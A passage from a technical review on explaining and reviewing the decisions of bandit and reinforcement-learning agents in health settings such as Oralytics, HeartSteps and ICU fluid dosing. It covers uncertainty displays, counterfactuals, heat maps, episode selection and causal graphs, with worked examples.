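A better flag for unusual choices would use the probability of choosing each arm. It would add the chosen arm's probability to those of all other arms that were no more likely, and be raised if the total is below 5%. A correct program would then trigger it in fewer than 5% of steps, however many arms there are and whatever the agent believes about them. With nine equally likely arms, the total is always 100%, so there are no false alarms. In the three-arm example from the tutorial by Russo and colleagues, the agent chose the arms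 about 82%, 0% and 18% of the time. The flag would be raised if the agent chose the second arm, which had 400 successes in 1,000 trials, but not if it chose the third, which had barely been tested.

An unusual choice may not be harmful, so a clinical team would want a separate warning for harm. The gap between the highest mean and the chosen arm's mean estimates how much this patient gives up. In round 2 the gap was $0.67 - 0.50 = 0.17$, but this estimate was based on a single result, so the display should show the number of results beside the gap. The team could agree on a maximum gap before the agent goes into use.

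### A band that misses the most probable values

The shaded band is supposed to be a highest density region, the set of most probable values that together hold the stated share of the probability. As a shortcut, Vares and colleagues start at the mean and widen the band equally on both sides until it holds that share. The half-width can't exceed the distance from the mean to 0 or to 1, whichever is nearer.

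The shortcut works when the belief is a fairly symmetric hump. In literature screening, where most papers are irrelevant, the belief is often lopsided. A strategy that starts at Beta(1, 1) and fails 19 times without discounting ends at Beta(1, 20), which has a mean of 0.048. The most probable half of its values runs from 0 to 0.034. The shortcut shades the range from 0.018 to 0.077, so it leaves out the values next to 0, which are the most probable. At a 95% setting, the band can get no wider than 0 to 0.095, which holds only 86% of the probability. A correct program's draws then fall outside the band 14% of the time instead of 5%.

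Discounting makes the mismatch much worse. Under the rule that shrinks the counts of every arm, 100 idle steps at $\gamma = 0.95$ multiply the counts by $0.95^{100} \approx 0.0059$. Counts of 3 and 9 become about 0.018 and 0.053. The mean is still 0.25, but once both counts are below 1, the Beta density is highest at the two ends and lowest in between. For counts this small, the chance of a draw above 0.99 is approximately

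$$P(\theta > 0.99) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}\times 0.01^{\beta} = 0.25 \times 0.78 \approx 0.20$$

By the same reasoning, the chance of a draw below 0.01 is about $0.75 \times 0.92 = 0.69$. About eight in nine of this arm's draws fall below 0.01 or above 0.99, although a developer who sees its mean of 0.25 would expect draws near 0.25.

For this belief, the shortcut shades everything from 0 to 0.5, whether it is set to 25%, 50% or 95%. That range holds about 75% of the probability, nearly all of it below 0.01. The stretch from 0.01 to 0.5 takes up almost the whole band on the screen but holds about 6% of the probability. Draws above 0.99 make up a fifth of the total, but they look rare because they fall in the unshaded part. The true 50% region consists of two slivers at 0 and 1, far too thin to draw. The snapshot's logarithmic scale also works poorly for this arm, because half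 of its draws are below one billionth.

An arm would seldom stay idle for 100 steps, since draws near 1 tend to get it chosen again. But the U shape appears as soon as both counts fall below 1, which takes 43 idle steps in this example. A lower bound on the counts, like the one Vares mentions, limits the effect if the bound is high enough.

Step 228 may be a case of this. A draw above 0.99 is practically impossible from Beta(3, 9) and happens one time in 100 from Beta(1, 1), so arm 7's draw of about 1.0 suggests that the agent had very little evidence left on that arm. The sharp rise in the arm's mean also fits, since one success moves the mean from 0.25 to only 0.31 with counts of 3 and 9, but to 0.95 with counts of 0.018 and 0.053. If that is what happened, the discount had erased arm 7's record, the agent drew a value near 1 from a belief that usually gives values near 0 or 1, and a single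 relevant paper then raised the arm's mean almost to 1. "Exploration" would then be a weak explanation of the choice, and a developer who knew this would ask whether $\gamma$ was too low.

The evidence-count plot contains the numbers needed for the check. A program can compute the band as a true highest density region by adding values, densest first, until they hold the required share of the probability. A simpler remedy is to print each draw's percentile and the arm's total count, $\alpha + \beta$, next to the snapshot's bars.

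### When the choice depends on the person

A contextual bandit gives a more interesting answer to "why this choice?", because facts about the person affect it. In Oralytics, the trial of toothbrushing prompts, the agent predicts the reward with and without a prompt. Its model is linear, so whatever doesn't depend on the prompt cancels out in the difference, which leaves

$$r(s, \text{prompt}) - r(s, \text{no prompt}) = f(s)^{\top}\beta$$

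This difference is the advantage of sending a prompt. $f(s)$ contains five features of the participant's state: time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts, whether the participant opened the app the day before, and a constant. The weights $\beta$ determine how much each feature raises or lowers the benefit of a prompt, in seconds of brushing.

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent's starting belief about each weight. The mean was 0 for every weight except the one for opening the app, where it was 53 seconds. The standard deviations were 12, 33, 35, 56 and 17, in the order of the features above.

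From these one can work out how the agent would have regarded its first participants. Take an evening decision for someone who has brushed poorly (a coded value of −0.7) and received few prompts (−0.6). If this person did not open the app yesterday, the expected advantage is 0 and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{12^2 + (0.7\times 33)^2 + (0.6\times 35)^2 + 17^2} \approx 37.5$$

so the chance that a prompt helps is 50%. If the person did open the app, the expected advantage is 53, the standard deviation is 67.4 and the chance is 78%.

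An explanation by features would correctly attribute the extra 28 percentage points to the app, but it would omit that the whole difference came from the agent's starting belief, before any participant in the trial had supplied evidence for it. Later in the trial, the evidence came from all participants, because the agent fitted one model to their pooled data each week. The team pooled the data because each person contributed only 140 decisions. In simulations run after the trial, pooling gave an average of 69.7 seconds of brushing, compared with 69.4 seconds with a separate model for each person. By that estimate, separate models would have let the team explain a prompt from the participant's own record, while reducing average brushing by about 0.3 seconds.

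### The limits on the probability

Classical Thompson sampling would send the prompt with exactly the probability that the advantage is positive, 50% or 78% in these examples. Oralytics passes the advantage through the S-shaped function $\rho$ first and averages the result over the agent's belief. In their paper on monitoring, Trella and colleagues give the function as

$$\rho(x) = L_{\min} + \frac{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}{\left[1 + c\,e^{-bx}\right]^{k}}$$

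where $x$ is the advantage, $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest probabilities allowed, and $b$, $c$ and $k$ set the shape of the curve. *reBandit* (2024), which describes an agent for reducing cannabis use, sets the limits at 0.2 and 0.8. An earlier Oralytics design, in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022), simply cut off the probabilities at 0.1 and 0.9 in its simulations. Researchers impose such limits for the sake of later analysis. If the agent always sent a prompt in some state, the records would contain nothing about how people in that state brush without one.

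The limits on the probability of sending a prompt can fully explain a choice. Suppose the agent calculates that a prompt would almost certainly help a participant a great deal. With an upper limit of 0.8, it still withholds the prompt one time in five. It does so because the researchers wanted a comparison, not because of the participant's brushing or use of the app, so a chart of feature weights would mislead the reader. The trace should therefore include both the probability that the advantage is positive and the probability the agent used to make the choice.

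The S shape has a different purpose. Without it, the probability of sending a prompt may vary greatly between repetitions of the same study, according to *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024), the documentation for the cannabis agent. For example, if a prompt makes no difference, chance variation in the data pushes the estimated advantage slightly above or below 0. The probability that the advantage is positive might then be 0.9 in one run and 0.1 in the next, however many people take part. A smooth curve gives nearly the same probability of sending a prompt for all advantages close to 0, so that probability changes little between runs.

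This rule makes the probability harder to interpret. For example, with invented settings of $L_{\min} = 0.2$, $L_{\max} = 0.8$, $c = k = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, an agent whose estimated advantage for the prompt is 1 second, with no uncertainty, sends it with probability 0.51. An agent whose estimate is 2.5 seconds with a standard deviation of 40 sends it with the same probability, although that estimate barely indicates whether the prompt helps or hurts. The classical rule would give probabilities of 1 and 0.52. Because the probability no longer equals the chance that the prompt is the better action, a display for a contextual agent like this one needs to show the expected advantage and its standard deviation as well.

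### Other ways to explain a contextual choice

People often explain a decision by describing a case in which it would have been different. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) covers methods that do this by generating a similar state in which the agent would take a different action. According to the paper, researchers have so far applied these methods only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. If an agent randomizes, the same state can produce a different action with another random number, so one can compare probabilities instead. In the Oralytics example, the classical probability for the participant who opened the app would have been 50% instead of 78% if the app had stayed closed.

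Several recent systems rely on weights that people can read. *Scalable and Interpretable Contextual Bandits* (2025) presents a prototype for choosing retail offers, with a logistic regression whose weights staff can query through a language model. This may suit staff who can't read a table of coefficients, but it adds a step where errors can enter. Someone has to check that the language model's explanation matches the weights, and that the weights, rather than a random draw or a limit, determined the choice.

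*No One Size Fits All* (2026) uses bandits to choose how to rewrite a question before a language model answers it. One of its agents, a form of UCB, keeps a separate matrix $\mathbf{A}_a$ and vector $\mathbf{b}_a$ for each arm, and the arm's weights are $\mathbf{A}_a^{-1}\mathbf{b}_a$. A developer can use these separate weights to explain why one arm beat another for a given input. The weights of a rarely chosen arm need careful interpretation because they may be based on only a handful of cases.

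Weights are readable only if the features mean something to the reader. *OLIVIA* (2026) applies contextual bandits to language-model agents that work through a task in steps. The context for each choice is the task plus the entire history up to that point. Every decision therefore has its own context, so we can't explain a choice by saying that the action worked in, for example, six out of ten similar cases.

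Designers can also take the randomness out of the choice. *Laplacian Kernelized Bandit* builds a UCB agent and a Thompson sampling agent on the same model. For an option with estimated reward $\mu$ and uncertainty $\sigma$, the two agents calculate these scores:

$$\text{UCB: } \mu + \beta_t\,\sigma \qquad\qquad \text{Thompson sampling: } \mu + \nu_t\, z\,\sigma$$

The factors $\beta_t$ and $\nu_t$ set the amount of exploration, and $z$ is a random number from a standard normal distribution. A UCB score is the sum of an estimate and a bonus for uncertainty, and the same data lead to the same choice unless two scores tie, so a doctor can get a complete reason for the choice. But UCB gives every other option a probability of 0, which makes its records much less useful for estimating how another policy would have done.

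Mutti, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *A Classification View on Meta Learning Bandits*, go further and make the exploration itself readable. They object that common bandit algorithms explore on opaque statistical grounds, whereas a physician overseeing treatment needs to follow what the algorithm is doing. Their method starts from a fixed collection of known bandits, which can be thought of as types of patient who respond differently to the same treatments. It learns a decision tree in advance, in which each branching point tests how well some treatment works and the results narrow down the new patient's type. The agent then gives the best treatment for that type.

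The physician can read the whole plan before it starts. The plan can also be quick, with regret from exploration that grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of rounds, while the regret of common algorithms grows with the square root of that number. Both advantages depend on the new patient belonging to one of the known types. A patient who belongs to none of them still reaches the end of a branch and gets the treatment listed there, with an explanation that looks just as clear as anyone else's.

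## Explaining and reviewing agents whose actions have delayed effects

A complete trace of a bandit's choice contains the whole reason for it, because everything that determines the choice is in the computer's memory at the time. A reinforcement-learning agent in intensive care, however, may withhold a drug now because of rewards it predicts in six hours. To explain that choice, a tool has to explain the prediction, which depends on what the agent will do in the meantime.

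### A worse first hour

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an agent spends three hours treating a patient with low blood pressure and can start with a large or a small dose of fluid. The hourly reward rises as blood pressure gets closer to its target and falls if fluid collects in the lungs. A large dose raises the pressure at once but harms the lungs later. A small dose raises it less at first, and the agent follows it with a second small dose in hour 2.

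| First action | Expected reward, hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Action value ($\gamma = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large dose | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.78 |
| Small dose | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.85 |

We calculate the action values backwards from hour 3. After the small dose, hour 3 is worth 0.9. The value from the start of hour 2 is therefore $0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 1.61$, and the value from the start of hour 1 is $0.4 + 0.9 \times 1.61 = 1.85$. For the large dose, the same steps give −0.25 from the start of hour 2 and 0.78 from the start of hour 1.

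An agent that picks the highest action value gives the small dose, which would look like a mistake to a reviewer who saw only the first hour. The same reviewer could miss a real mistake, such as a discount factor wrongly set to 0.3. The action values would then be 1.02 for the large dose and 0.72 for the small one, so the agent would give the large dose and collect the higher immediate reward. In this example, the agent's choice switches between the two doses at a discount factor of about 0.47.

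The value of 1.85 also holds only if someone gives the second small dose. If a doctor follows the agent's advice once but gives nothing in hour 2, the expected rewards for the last two hours might drop to 0 and −0.2. The small dose would then be worth 0.24, much less than the large one. A display for doctors should therefore show the agent's planned next actions alongside the action values.

### Comparing action values

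The most direct explanation of such a choice is the list of action values. The input is the current state, the computation is one estimate per available action, and the output is a row of numbers or coloured tiles. PolicyExplainer, which Mishra, Soni and colleagues presented in *Why?* (2021), draws a tile for each action and puts a border around the one the agent prefers. It also ranks states by how much the choice matters:

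$$C(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_a Q(s,a)$$

where $N$ is the number of actions. In the first hour of the example this is $1.85 - 1.31 = 0.54$. If all the actions in a state have nearly the same value, the score is close to 0 and a reviewer would probably skip that state. But the ranking uses the agent's own estimates. An agent that has wrongly learned that two doses are equally good will put exactly that state at the bottom of the list.

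Action values are also hard to interpret for anyone who didn't design the reward. A value of 1.85, for example, is neither a probability of survival nor a number of days. One of the three HIV researchers who tried PolicyExplainer suggested showing confidence values instead. Many agents choose using action probabilities from one network, rather than by comparing action values, and have another network that estimates values during training. For these agents, the list of values is more like a separate assessment of the choice than its cause.

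### Why, why not and when

PolicyExplainer also answers questions in the form of rules. Its input is a list of states with the agent's preferred action in each. From this list it trains a decision tree, which predicts the action from a series of yes-or-no tests on the state's features. Mishra and colleagues get the three kinds of answer as follows:

- **Why this action?** The program follows the state down the tree and displays the conditions along the path.
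- **Why not that one?** It finds the most similar state in which the agent would take the other action, and displays the rules for both states.
- **When does the agent take this action?** It displays the three rules that cover the most states with that action.

In one demonstration, a robot can carry two boxes but delivers them one at a time because the researchers trained it to be cautious. The action values show only that picking up the second box is worth slightly less than moving on. The rules are more informative because they show that the robot never picks up a box while holding one.

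That shows a developer what the robot does but not why, because a rule contains only features of the present state and nothing about future rewards. In the fluid example, the answer to "why the small dose?" might be "blood pressure is between 55 and 65, and the patient has had no fluid in the last two hours". This leaves out the harm to the lungs in hour 3, which is why the agent prefers the small dose.

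The decision tree is also a separate model from the agent, so its explanations may not be faithful, meaning they may not match what actually produced the agent's choices. Mishra and colleagues report that their trees agree with the agent in at least 99% of states. That could still leave about 100 disagreements among the box robot's 10,368 states, and the percentage gives no extra weight to states where an error would be dangerous. Agreement also doesn't establish faithfulness, because the tree can choose the same action for a different reason. If the amount of virus and the number of infected cells rise together, the tree may test one while the agent's network responds to the other. The tree and the agent would then agree until a patient arrived in whom the measurements diverged.

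Ten computer science students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning compared PolicyExplainer's pictures with text generated by an older method as explanations of a simulated taxi's moves. They took about 40 seconds to understand the answer to a "why" question with the pictures and 98 seconds with the text. For "why not" questions the times were 59 and 87 seconds, and for "when" questions there was no difference. These times leave out the text trials that participants gave up on, so they probably make the text look better than it was. The students also rated the pictures as clearer, less tiring and better for their trust in the agent.

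However, they interpreted the explanation correctly in every trial they finished, with either interface. The comparison is therefore evidence that the pictures are quicker and more pleasant to use. It doesn't test whether the higher trust was justified. That would require including some agents that deserve less trust, as experiments with planted faults do.

### A better sequence of doses

When effects are delayed, changing one action may not be enough to change the outcome. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, therefore look for an alternative to a whole sequence. Their main example is insulin for type 1 diabetes. The input is an hour of treatment, with a glucose reading and a dose every three minutes, and the output is a similar sequence of doses that earns a higher reward. An earlier method, in *Counterfactual Explanations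 in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021), limits how many actions may differ from the original. That suits a choice among a few treatments, but insulin doses vary continuously, so Dong and colleagues measure how far the doses move:

$$D = \sum_{i} \frac{|a_i - a'_i|}{|a_i| + \delta}$$

Here $a_i$ is the original dose at step $i$, $a'_i$ is the new dose, and $\delta$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. They then train a second agent in a simulator of diabetic patients to maximize total reward minus a penalty proportional to $D$. In their illustration, the reward was 12.8 for the original hour and 13.7 for the best alternative, which was at a distance of 1.13. Changing each of the 20 doses by about 6% would give that distance, as would slightly more than doubling one dose. The alternative also followed a rule that a doctor might impose, a fixed dose of 0.03 units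 whenever glucose was below 100 mg/dL.

If the original dose was zero, the measure's denominator is just $\delta$, so even a tiny added dose can count as a huge change. The search will therefore tend to avoid alternatives that give insulin when the agent gave none, even though a missed dose is the kind of fault a doctor might want to find.

A better sequence of actions doesn't prove that the agent made a mistake. Dong and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated moon landing, where it found a better run for 81% of the recorded segments. Rerunning the original policy, without searching for improvements, found one for 61%, so some of the improvement must come from luck or from less random behaviour in the rerun. For a real patient, the claim that a different dose would have been better is only as reliable as the simulator. That claim is about the patient's body and doesn't explain why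 the agent chose its dose.

### Heat maps of influential inputs

A heat map shows which parts of a single state most affect the output of the agent's network. A program obscures or alters each part of the input in turn and measures how much the output changes, or it estimates this sensitivity from the network's gradients. It then colours the parts with the largest effect. For a game the result is a picture with bright patches, and for a patient it might be a table of vital signs with some cells highlighted.

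People tend to read more into the bright patches on a heat map than the computation supports. In Breakout, a game where a bouncing ball knocks bricks out of a wall, a bright patch around a gap in the wall looks like evidence that the agent is aiming for the gap. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020), Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested this reading by editing the game to move the gap. The bright patch did not reliably move with it, which suggests that the network was responding at least partly to the location rather than the gap. They concluded that heat maps are suitable for generating hypotheses about an agent, which then need to be tested by experiment.

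Practitioners seem to have similar reservations. Metz, Bykovets and colleagues (2023), in *VISITOR*, interviewed reinforcement-learning experts who considered heat maps valuable in general but doubted their validity. None regularly used such explanation tools.

A developer can easily run the corresponding experiment on a treatment agent. If the map highlights lactate, a blood measure that rises in shock, the developer can change the lactate value in a recorded state and see whether the recommended dose changes. Keeping the altered patient realistic is harder, since the agent may never have seen normal lactate together with every other sign of severe shock in training. Programs that generate altered states automatically can also produce unrealistic ones. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* shows an altered state from the game Ms Pac-Man in which the agent moves left instead of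 right, but Ms Pac-Man is missing from the picture.

### Choosing which episodes to review

Some faults appear only across many steps. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) give the example of a music service that plays the same song in response to 10% of requests. The service plays the song too often, but explanations of single choices don't reveal this because the song is a reasonable choice each time.

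A reviewer therefore needs to see longer stretches of behaviour but can't watch thousands of episodes. HIGHLIGHTS, a method from 2018, selects the states with the largest gap between the best and worst action values. According to *TREX* (2026), it then adds the states and actions around each of them to make a short clip. Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, rank whole episodes instead. For an episode $\tau$ with $|\tau|$ steps, the score is

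$$I_\tau = \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s,a') - \min_{a'} Q(s,a')\right] \times R(s,a)$$

The best-performing version of $R$ measures how close the agent is to its goal, using the agent's estimate of the state's value. In a simulated moon landing, the five top-ranked episodes had an average reward of 207 and lasted 319 steps on average. Ranking by the gap alone picked five episodes that all ran to the 1,000-step limit, with an average reward of 117.

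This ranking is useful for showing what an agent does when things go well, but a hospital mostly needs to see what it does when they go badly. Suppose one patient's stay has an average gap of 1 and a closeness to the goal of 0.9, while a second patient, who is dying, has an average gap of 2 and a closeness of 0.2. Multiplying the two numbers gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4, so the first patient ranks higher even though the agent's decisions mattered more for the second. A reviewer looking for faults should start with the episodes that had the worst outcomes and add a random sample to see what is typical.

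Clifford and colleagues also test the episode they select. At each step, they make the agent take a different action from its original one, then let it continue under its policy. Every alternative to their selected episode did worse on their main measures. Some alternatives to the episode selected by the gap alone did better, which they consider a failure of that selection method. For debugging, those better alternatives may be the paper's most valuable result, because each shows a step where the agent could perhaps have done better. The procedure requires a simulator, and Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking is less informative for a fully trained agent, whose episodes are nearly all alike.

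### Grouping similar states

Another way to reduce the number of episodes to review is to combine the moments they share. Early tools mostly left this to the user. *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL* (2020) introduced Vizarel, which let developers explore an agent's states and behaviour interactively. The paper listed healthcare as a future use because healthcare states have no natural visual form.

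VISITOR, published three years later, places every state on a flat map so that similar states are close together, and draws each episode as a path across the map. One of its views merges states that are closer than a set distance and bundles the paths between them. Thick lines show what the agent usually does, and highlighted points show where episodes split. A developer could start with those points, where a different action or patient response sent the episode another way.

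In a first study, experts found the map hard to interpret and made little use of it. Metz and colleagues then added more views, including the one that highlights where episodes split. Four experts rated that view 5.5 out of 7 on average, and one called it a favourite. *A Visual Analytics System to Understand Behaviors of Multi Agents in Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Rhee and Shin, 2025) presents MARLViz, a visual analysis tool for comparing how several agents that learn together behave under different environment settings.

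In medicine, any such map may merge patients who should stay apart. Two patients may match on 40 measurements but differ on one, such as kidney function, that rules out a drug for one of them. If the agent then treats them differently, the map will appear to show it treating the same state in two ways. A reviewer needs to be able to open a merged point and see the original values.

### After-action review

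A map or a ranking does not come with a procedure for reviewing the agent. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues adapt the after-action review, which the US Army has used since the 1970s. The reviewer answers a fixed set of questions in writing: what should have happened, what did happen, and why. In their version, the reviewer answers these questions first about the whole episode, then about a single decision, and finally about the agent's explanation of that decision.

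One example follows an invented reviewer, Jane, as she examines an agent that the researchers trained to play a strategy game. Players buy troops every 30 seconds to fight in two lanes. Jane starts with the timeline of a lost game and sees that the agent's base in the bottom lane begins to collapse at decision 13. The enemy gained its advantage there at decision 11, when it bought nine soldiers. The agent had predicted that it would buy one unit of another type. Before watching the next decision, Jane writes down that the agent should defend the bottom lane. The agent buys troops for the top lane instead.

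At the explanation level, Jane opens the tree of futures that the agent considered. At decision 13, the agent estimated a 98.7% chance of winning with one purchase, but only 0.5% with a nearly identical purchase that had one fewer of the weakest soldiers. Nothing in the game justifies that difference, so Jane reports that the part of the agent that predicts the next state is probably oversensitive.

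The written prediction is the most useful part to copy. Clinicians who know that the patient died will easily find something wrong with the last dose. If they write down the dose they think is right for that hour before they learn the outcome, they can compare the actual dose with a judgment that hindsight didn't influence. The same form would suit clinicians who review simulated patient courses.

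The review can also lead to automatic tests. Once somebody has seen the jump from 98.7% to 0.5%, a program can search every recorded state for pairs of similar actions with very different values. It can also look for impossible predictions, such as a rise in a base's health in the strategy game or a fall in the total fluid a hospital patient has received. Tabatabai and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reviewers who used the procedure found more bugs, but for the three-level version they offer only Jane's story.

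A suspicion that no impossible value can confirm, such as "this agent gives up too early on the sickest patients", needs a different treatment. Rachum and colleagues propose turning it into a number:

$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\pi(a \mid o)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a fixed set of situations and $a$ is an action. For this suspicion, $\mathcal{D}$ might be 200 recorded hours with dangerously low blood pressure, and $a$ would be "no treatment". The result is the average probability that the agent withholds treatment in those hours. Developers can calculate it for every version of the agent without running new episodes, and see when in training it rose. The weak point is the choice of situations, because policies lead to different states and a new version may behave strangely in a recorded state that it would never reach by itself. Rachum and colleagues describe how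 existing methods could explain why such a number is high, but they don't implement any of them.

### Risk values on a graph of states

Vizarel and VISITOR mainly display recorded data and leave the interpretation to the user. Several newer systems also compute an interpretation, which saves work but gives a reviewer more to verify. One of them, *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), summarizes an agent as a graph. It collects 500 episodes, groups similar states into nodes, and connects the nodes with arrows for the agent's actions. Each arrow is labelled with how often the action leads from one node to the other.

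They also give each node two numbers, an estimate of the future reward for the task and an estimate of the future cost of breaking safety limits, such as hitting a wall. The researchers train the networks that produce these estimates separately and keep the agent fixed, so the method also works on an agent whose internals are inaccessible. In the fluid example, such a display could show the benefit to blood pressure separately from the risk to the lungs, a trade-off that isn't visible in a single action value of 1.85.

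A developer can use the graph to find high-risk nodes, force bad actions there, and see how the agent responds. The same risk estimate can also serve as a safeguard, with a separate safety policy replacing any action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold.

Shefin and colleagues measured how well the graph matched the agent in a simulated navigation task, in more detail than most papers on such tools do. In the table, a lower error is better.

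| Agent | Graph predicts the agent's action | Error in risk value | Error in task value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63% | 45% | 30% |
| Original, under attack | 43% | 43% | 39% |
| Three agents with safety methods | 32–34% | 33–63% | 26–33% |

The explanation is least faithful for the agents with safety methods, which are the ones a hospital would consider using. For these agents, the graph predicts the wrong action about two times in three. According to the paper's introduction, the risk error is less than 33.5% even under attack, but only one of the five agents in the results has an error that low.

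Averaging risk within a node can also hide a dangerous state. If a node combines 99 states with a risk of 0.01 each and one with a risk of 0.90, it shows a risk of about 0.02. A reviewer looking for high-risk nodes will miss the dangerous state, so the display should also show the highest risk in each node.

Shefin and colleagues asked 270 people what an agent would do, why, and whether it would succeed. For unsafe agents, people answered 60% of the questions correctly whether or not the graph they saw included the two risk values. For safe agents, they answered 77% correctly with the values and 74% without them. The values therefore seem to have added little for readers, though they may still help a developer who wants to attack or repair the agent.

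### Cause-and-effect graphs

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) is meant to show how one part of a situation affects another. Its main example is also a strategy game. Experts first choose understandable features, here the number of units of each type on each side. For every ordered pair of features, a program then fits a model that predicts the change in the second from the first, holding the other features constant. The program uses the model to estimate how the second feature would change if the first rose one standard deviation above its average. If at least 97.5% of the estimates are on the same side of zero, it draws an arrow.

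The global graph covers all episodes, and a local graph covers a single moment. In one local graph, an arrow leads from the agent's barracks to its long-range soldiers, and another leads from those soldiers to fewer heavy enemy units. The player can read this as a plan to build barracks, train long-range soldiers, and then destroy the heavy units. This format works well for delayed effects because it shows the intermediate steps.

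But some arrows describe the game rather than the agent. More barracks lead to more soldiers whoever is playing. Similarly, in a hospital, an arrow from a drug to blood pressure would describe the drug's effect and look much the same whether the agent was good or bad.

The arrows are causal only if the chosen features include everything relevant. The game agent receives a map of 16 by 16 squares with 27 facts about each, while the experts' features are counts. Two armies of the same size have the same count even if one is at the enemy's gate and the other is in a far corner, so an effect of position can look like an effect of army size. This problem is familiar and severe in patient records because doctors give more fluid to sicker patients. If the features don't capture how sick the patients were, the graph may contain a misleading arrow from fluid to death.

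To check faithfulness, Zhang and colleagues used local graphs to predict the agent's actions in four simulated environments, with accuracy between 86% and 91%. An ordinary decision tree did better in the simplest environment (94% against 91%) and worse in the other three, by two to six percentage points. The tests used raw state features and actions, and excluded moments when the graph had no arrow leading to the action. The strategy graphs use counts of units instead, so these accuracy figures don't apply to them.

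Eight experienced players then tried to predict what would happen next in the game. They were right in all eight cases with the local graph, and in four of eight with a display of feature importance and earlier states. Zhang and colleagues call this exploratory. One player thought a pair of mutually negative arrows was a contradiction until the experimenter explained that they represented a trade-off. A busy doctor would have no experimenter there to explain the graph.

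Zhang and colleagues state that their graphs stand in for the policy's behaviour and don't recover the agent's internal reasoning. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) gets closer by using the same causal model to train the agent and to explain it. An error in that model then affects both the agent and the explanation, and should affect them in the same way.

### A policy small enough to show whole

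Faithfulness is much less of a problem when the policy is small enough to read in full. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) built such a policy for treating low blood pressure in intensive care. They started with 15,653 stays and looked for groups of similar patients whom doctors had treated differently. This reduced 102,844 time points to 19 "decision regions". The model makes recommendations only in those regions and follows the doctors' usual practice elsewhere. Its four options are no treatment, fluids, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), or both.

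The complete policy has only 19 regions and four options, so it fits in one figure. This let the researchers put three versions, each trained with a different reward, side by side with what doctors did. In region 2, blood pressure was only slightly low and most other measurements looked normal. The version rewarded for raising blood pressure favoured vasopressors, as the doctors did, while the two versions with rewards based on mortality or survival recommended no treatment. Readers can see from the comparison that the disagreement comes from the choice of reward.

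The figure also showed recommendations that a doctor might reject. In regions 6 and 7, the model tended to recommend both fluids and vasopressors. Patients in region 6 had already received a lot of both and needed high levels of oxygen, so additional fluid might enter their lungs. In regions 17 and 18, where blood pressure was lowest, two of the three versions recommended no treatment. The researchers suggest that these patients usually did badly whatever the doctors did, so the model estimated little benefit from treating them.

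This clarity comes partly from leaving out detail. The model doesn't specify a drug or a dose, and it has no recommendation to add where doctors already agree, even if they agree on something harmful. The way patients are assigned to regions is also hard to inspect, because a program compares up to 123 variables using a measure of similarity that it learned from data. A doctor can read the recommendation for region 6 in a second, but would need to look at individual patients to find out whether the people in region 6 are alike.

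## Testing whether a pattern in a chart could be chance

An accurate chart can still mislead, because an agent that chooses partly at random can produce a striking pattern by luck. Take the trial of HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people with mildly high blood pressure to walk more. Five times a day, an agent decided whether to send the user a walking suggestion. In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined up to 90 days of data from each of the trial's 91 users, and two of the charts stood out.

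For user 1, the agent's forecasts stayed above zero after the first few days, as if it had quickly learned that suggestions always helped this person. For user 2, the forecasts depended on a feature called variation, which is 1 if the person's step count at that time of day has recently varied more than usual. The forecasts were mostly positive when variation was 0 and mostly negative when it was 1, as if the agent had learned when not to send user 2 suggestions.

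### The standardized advantage

Each user had a separate agent, which started from a belief based on an earlier trial. Like the Oralytics agent, it multiplied features of the user's state, $f(s)$, by a list of weights to estimate the benefit of a suggestion. The features were variation, location, recent use of the app (engagement), the number of recent suggestions (dosage) and a constant. The reward was the logarithm of the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. The charts plot the standardized advantage:

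$$\hat\Delta(s) = \frac{\mu^{\top} f(s) - \eta}{\sqrt{f(s)^{\top}\,\Sigma\, f(s)}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the agent's belief about the weights. The threshold $\eta$ accounts for the later harm of sending too many suggestions. The numerator is the expected benefit minus $\eta$, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the agent's belief about the benefit.

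The agent converted this number into a probability of sending a suggestion, between 0.2 and 0.8. The formula in the paper's appendix gives a probability of 0.2 when the standardized advantage is zero or less, about 0.51 when it is 0.5, and 0.8 when it is about 1.15 or more.

The line can climb even if the agent's estimate of the benefit stays the same. Suppose the expected benefit is 0.3, the threshold is 0.1, and the standard deviation is 0.4. The standardized advantage is then 0.5. If more data halve the standard deviation, the standardized advantage rises to 1.0.

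### Why luck can look like learning

A full chart has 450 points, five a day for 90 days, but they provide far less evidence than 450 independent points would. Each forecast reuses nearly all the data from the previous one, so an early run of luck affects many later points.

A fair coin shows how strong this effect can be. Toss it many times and keep a running count of heads minus tails. Most people would expect heads to be ahead about half the time, but the count tends to stay on one side of zero for long periods. In a long series, the chance that heads is ahead either at least 90% of the time or at most 10% of the time is

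$$2 \times \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.41$$

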